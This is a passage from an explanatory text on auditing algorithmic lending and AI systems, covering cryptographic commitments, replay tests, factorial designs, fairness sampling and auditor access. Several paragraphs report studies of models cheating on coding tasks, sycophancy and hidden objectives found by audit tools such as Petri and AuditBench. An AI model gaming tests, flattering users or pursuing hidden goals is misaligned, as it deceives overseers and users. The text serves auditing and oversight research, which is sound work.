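A lender might promise to judge every applicant in May by the same model, and then quietly use a harsher one for some of them. Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed a way to check such promises even if the model is a trade secret. Their main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works much like a sealed envelope:

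1. In April, the lender puts its model and its approval threshold in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the file.
2. In May, it uses the model to decide applications.
3. In September, it gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

If the hashes match, the lender finalized the file's contents before it saw any of the May applications. The auditor can then run the woman's application through the model in the file and check whether it gives her 42.2.

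The random number keeps the contents secret until September. Without it, a competitor could guess the contents and check each guess against the published hash. If the file held only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, the competitor would need at most 101 guesses.

Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the lender prove, without revealing the weights, that the committed model gives the woman a certain score. She could then check the result without an auditor. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is more practical for a scorecard than for a large language model.

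Commitments can also cover decisions that involve chance. Suppose the lender approves, at random, one in a hundred applicants it would otherwise refuse, to find out whether they repay. A manager who wants to help a cousin could try about a hundred random seeds, find one that selects the cousin, and commit to that. To prevent this, the lender can commit to its seed first and then combine it with a number it doesn't control, such as the result of the next national lottery.

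A lender that retrains its model every month has to publish a new commitment each time, before the new model makes any decisions. It could also commit to its training data, program and seed, so that an auditor could repeat the training and check the weights. This works only if training is exactly repeatable. If rounding changes the last digit of one weight, the hash will be completely different, and the auditor will have to compare the weights or the decisions directly.

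A match would establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the lender applied the same rules to everyone and didn't design them to disadvantage a particular person. The rules could still be inaccurate or unfair.

### Whether a factor made the difference

An auditor can check whether an input changed a scorecard's verdict by replaying the decision with only that input altered. If the system's answers vary from run to run, the auditor has to replay the decision many times. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans, and the auditor suspects that a stored note about an applicant leaving her job led to her refusal. The auditor restores a snapshot of the system from the time of the decision and runs her case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The model refuses her 14 times with the note and 6 times without. Chance typically shifts a difference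 like this by about 14 percentage points, and this one is 40, so the note very probably makes refusal more likely.

But the woman received only one decision, and the model might have refused her without the note too. Even if the true rates are exactly 70 and 30 per cent, the probability that the note caused her refusal could be anywhere from 57 to 100 per cent, for the same reason as with Ann's aspirin. Further runs wouldn't narrow the range. If the lender also saved the random numbers that the program used, the auditor could repeat her run without the note and get a single answer. That answer would still depend on how the program turns random numbers into words, since another program could use the same numbers differently.

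### Ten changes in one release

It's harder to test which change in a new release caused a fault, because each test may require training another version of the model. The GPT-4o update combined at least three changes. If a developer can include or leave out each of ten changes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions.

Engineers often look for a fault by removing half the changes, then half of those that remain, and so on. If one change is responsible, they need at most four tests to find it among ten. But if the fault requires two changes together, as with the lender's "both" rule, the first split may separate them, and the fault won't appear when either half is tested alone. Splitting ten changes evenly separates 25 of the 45 possible pairs.

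Statisticians use fractional factorial designs, which test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. A small example shows what this saves and what it costs. Three changes, A, B and C, have eight combinations, and a developer trains four of them:

| Version | A | B | C | Flattering answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 10 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 10 |
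| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 |

Perhaps 10 per cent of answers would be flattering without any of the changes, A and B add 10 points only when combined, and C does nothing. Or perhaps the rate would be 5 per cent without the changes, and each change adds 5 points by itself. Both accounts fit all four results exactly, because the design cannot separate the effect of C alone from the interaction between A and B. Training the same four versions again would not distinguish the accounts, but training a version with none of the changes would, since the first account predicts 10 per cent and the second predicts 5.

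With ten changes there are ten single effects and 45 possible interactions between pairs. The standard designs differ in how much they separate:

| Versions trained | What the results can separate |
|---|---|
| 16 | Single effects from one another, but not all of them from interactions between pairs |
| 32 | Single effects from one another and from all pairs, but not all pairs from one another |
| 128 | Single effects and all pairs from one another |
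| 1,024 | Everything, including interactions among larger groups |

The smaller designs are limited partly because they produce too few results. Sixteen results provide one average and 15 independent comparisons, which can't measure 55 separate effects (ten single effects and 45 pairs). Thirty-two results provide 31 comparisons, which leaves 21 for the 45 pairs after the ten single effects. In the 32-version design, the developer could also mistake an interaction among three changes for a single effect, and so has to assume that such interactions are small.

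Testing each change alone would take only 11 versions, and testing every pair as well would take 56, but the factorial designs give more precise estimates. A different random seed can change a model's behaviour, so a comparison between two versions may mostly reflect luck. In the 32-version design, the developer estimates the effect of each change by comparing the average of 16 versions with the average of the other 16, which makes the typical error a quarter as large as in a comparison between two versions. To match this by testing one change at a time, the developer would have to train each of the 11 versions 16 times, for a total of 176 training runs.

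Whether this is practical depends on the model's size. Fine-tuning the small model in the experiment with pandas took 42 minutes. At that rate, 32 versions would take about 22 hours, and all 1,024 would take a month. Few developers could afford to train 32 versions of a very large model. They could run the experiment on a smaller one, but the changes might interact differently in the smaller model.

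Interactions can also distort the audit itself. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one model acts as the auditor and invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. In one experiment, giving the auditor records and a description of a related test raised the same target model's average score for cheating on coding tasks from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. In another, they gave the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, real software to work from. This multiplied the odds of a higher sycophancy score by 0.28 when the target was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and by 3.58 when it was Grok 4.5. The two effects almost exactly cancel, so someone who averaged them would have concluded that the software made no difference. Each set-up had only 20 conversations, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

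*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that giving an auditor real instructions, tools and software raised a measure of how well its conversations pass for real ones from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, without significantly changing the rate of cheating. When Slater and colleagues used the same kind of materials, however, cheating scores fell in three of four combinations of auditor and target. A cheating rate from a single set-up may therefore reflect the set-up rather than the target.

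### Whether a system treats groups alike

A claim that the lender treats men and women alike is about many decisions, so no single replay can establish it. The auditor also has to settle what "alike" means, because a model can be equally accurate for both groups and still approve them at different rates. If 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other would default, a model that predicted every default correctly and rejected only those applicants would approve 90 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second.

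Comparing approval rates takes a large sample. Suppose the lender's true rates are 60 per cent for men and 57 per cent for women. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone typically moves the observed difference by 7 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 3-point gap by the usual statistical standard, the auditor needs about 4,200 applicants of each sex.

Even a difference between men's and women's results that isn't due to chance may come from differences in income or debt. To isolate the effect of sex, the auditor can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or in details that suggest it. If the scorecard is fixed, one pair is enough to show whether sex affects the result for that applicant. If the system can give different answers to the same application, the auditor has to submit each pair many times.

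If the system changes during the audit, the order in which the auditor submits applications matters. Suppose the auditor submits all the women's applications in March and all the men's in May. A woman with an income of $48,000 and a debt share of 30 per cent would score 50 and pass, while a man with the same figures would score 42.2 and fail. The effect of the April retraining would look like discrimination against men. Submitting the applications in random order prevents this, because any change in the model then affects both sexes about equally.

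Paired applications miss indirect discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's sex could mark down part-time workers, most of whom are women. Both applications in a pair would list the same job and get the same score. Real approval rates for men and women might reveal the difference, so the auditor needs them as well.

### Findings that expire

An audit covers only the versions that the auditor examined. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions from a lender's May model and finds no faults. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of that model's decisions are faulty. The lender then retrains the model in June. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained their models with a new seed, 4.6 per cent of ordinary predictions changed. If the lender's retraining changes the same share of decisions, and every change introduces a fault, up to 5.6 per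 cent of decisions could be faulty.

The auditor could run both models on the same 10,000 applications and check a sample of the 460 or so decisions that changed, rather than repeat the whole audit. This works only if the lender kept the May model and the same kinds of people are still applying. If a recession has brought in many applicants unlike those in May, the earlier finding may not hold even for a model that hasn't changed.

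Comparing versions is less useful for a language model, because the wording of its answers may change every time, mostly in ways that don't matter. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on topics unrelated to the training examples, as it did with the insecure code. An auditor who rechecks only the topics an update was trained on could miss the most important change.

### How much an auditor needs to see

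Many outside auditors have only black-box access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should also have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's weights and internal activity and train it further. The paper also calls for access to training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Companies worry that wider access will expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. The paper responds that auditors could work on the company's premises or through software that limits what they can copy.

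The blind audits give this argument only partial support. The team without the weights and training data failed to find the hidden objective, and Anthropic's agents relied on both kinds of access. But in AuditBench, the tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only prompts. The internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, and on several other kinds of model they helped little or made results worse. Wider access can't reduce what an auditor is able to find, since the auditor can ignore it, but an unskilled auditor may use it badly. The agents in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger auditor might benefit more.

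How much access an auditor needs also depends on the claim:

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| An input changed one decision | Permission to run the right snapshot on altered inputs, and a hash from the time to identify it |
| The lender treats groups alike | Many real decisions with each applicant's group, and permission to submit test cases |
| A change in training caused a behaviour | The training data and program, and enough computing power to retrain |
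| The network used a particular mechanism | The weights and internal activity, though several accounts may still fit |

An auditor investigating the woman's complaint can learn more from black-box access to the May model than from complete access to the September model. The timing of the lender's record-keeping can therefore matter more than how much the lender later lets an auditor see.

### Explanations from the audited company

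A company under audit may offer its own explanations of its model, such as SHAP scores. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey research showing that a company can deliberately make such explanations misleading, so that a discriminatory model appears to rely on harmless factors. They conclude that explanations produced after the fact can't certify that a model reasons fairly.

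An auditor can't establish from equal outcomes alone that a model treats groups equally. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different groups. The model approves both, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. An auditor who compared only the decisions would find nothing wrong, though the model might decide differently for the two groups if their debts were higher.

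An auditor can still test a company's explanation. Suppose the lender attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts and says that a debt share of 20 per cent would have led to approval. If the auditor enters 20 per cent in the snapshot and the result is still a refusal, the explanation is wrong. If the result is an approval, the statement about the debt share is right, but other factors could still have contributed to the refusal. The auditor should choose the test cases, preferably from real applications, and check that the model under test is the one the lender used for its customers.

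### Models that people can read

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that it's better to use an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard, than to explain an opaque one. If a simpler explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model. If it doesn't, it must be wrong about the model's decisions for some people. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it can be understood without a separate explanation.

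Rudin argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as other models, or nearly so, on records with meaningful fields, such as incomes and debts, once someone has prepared the data carefully. She cited a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial model used by American courts.

Upstart's model seems to predict better than a traditional seven-input model, but the traditional model isn't necessarily the best interpretable one that someone could build. Building a good one takes expert knowledge and may take a lot of computing. The company would also lose its trade secret, since a customer who can read a scorecard can copy it. This gives lenders a commercial reason to prefer opaque models even when they predict no better.

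Madsen and colleagues tried to make a language model easier to trace by labelling more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts and building those concepts into the model's calculations. They also trained the model on text with missing words, so removing a word to test its importance doesn't give it unfamiliar input. The part that handles concepts has 4 per cent of the model's parameters. In tests with increasing amounts of computing power, the loss of performance stayed small and roughly constant, and the concepts became easier to identify. The developer took these measurements itself, and its largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

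Even a large set of named concepts doesn't capture everything. If the remainder contributes most of an answer, an auditor can learn from the exact arithmetic only that the main cause is not one of the named concepts.

Interpretability also doesn't explain where a model's rules came from. The lender's two scorecards show that the weight on income fell in April, but not why the new repayment records differed from the old ones. To find out, an auditor would need evidence about the borrowers, including some the lender had turned away.
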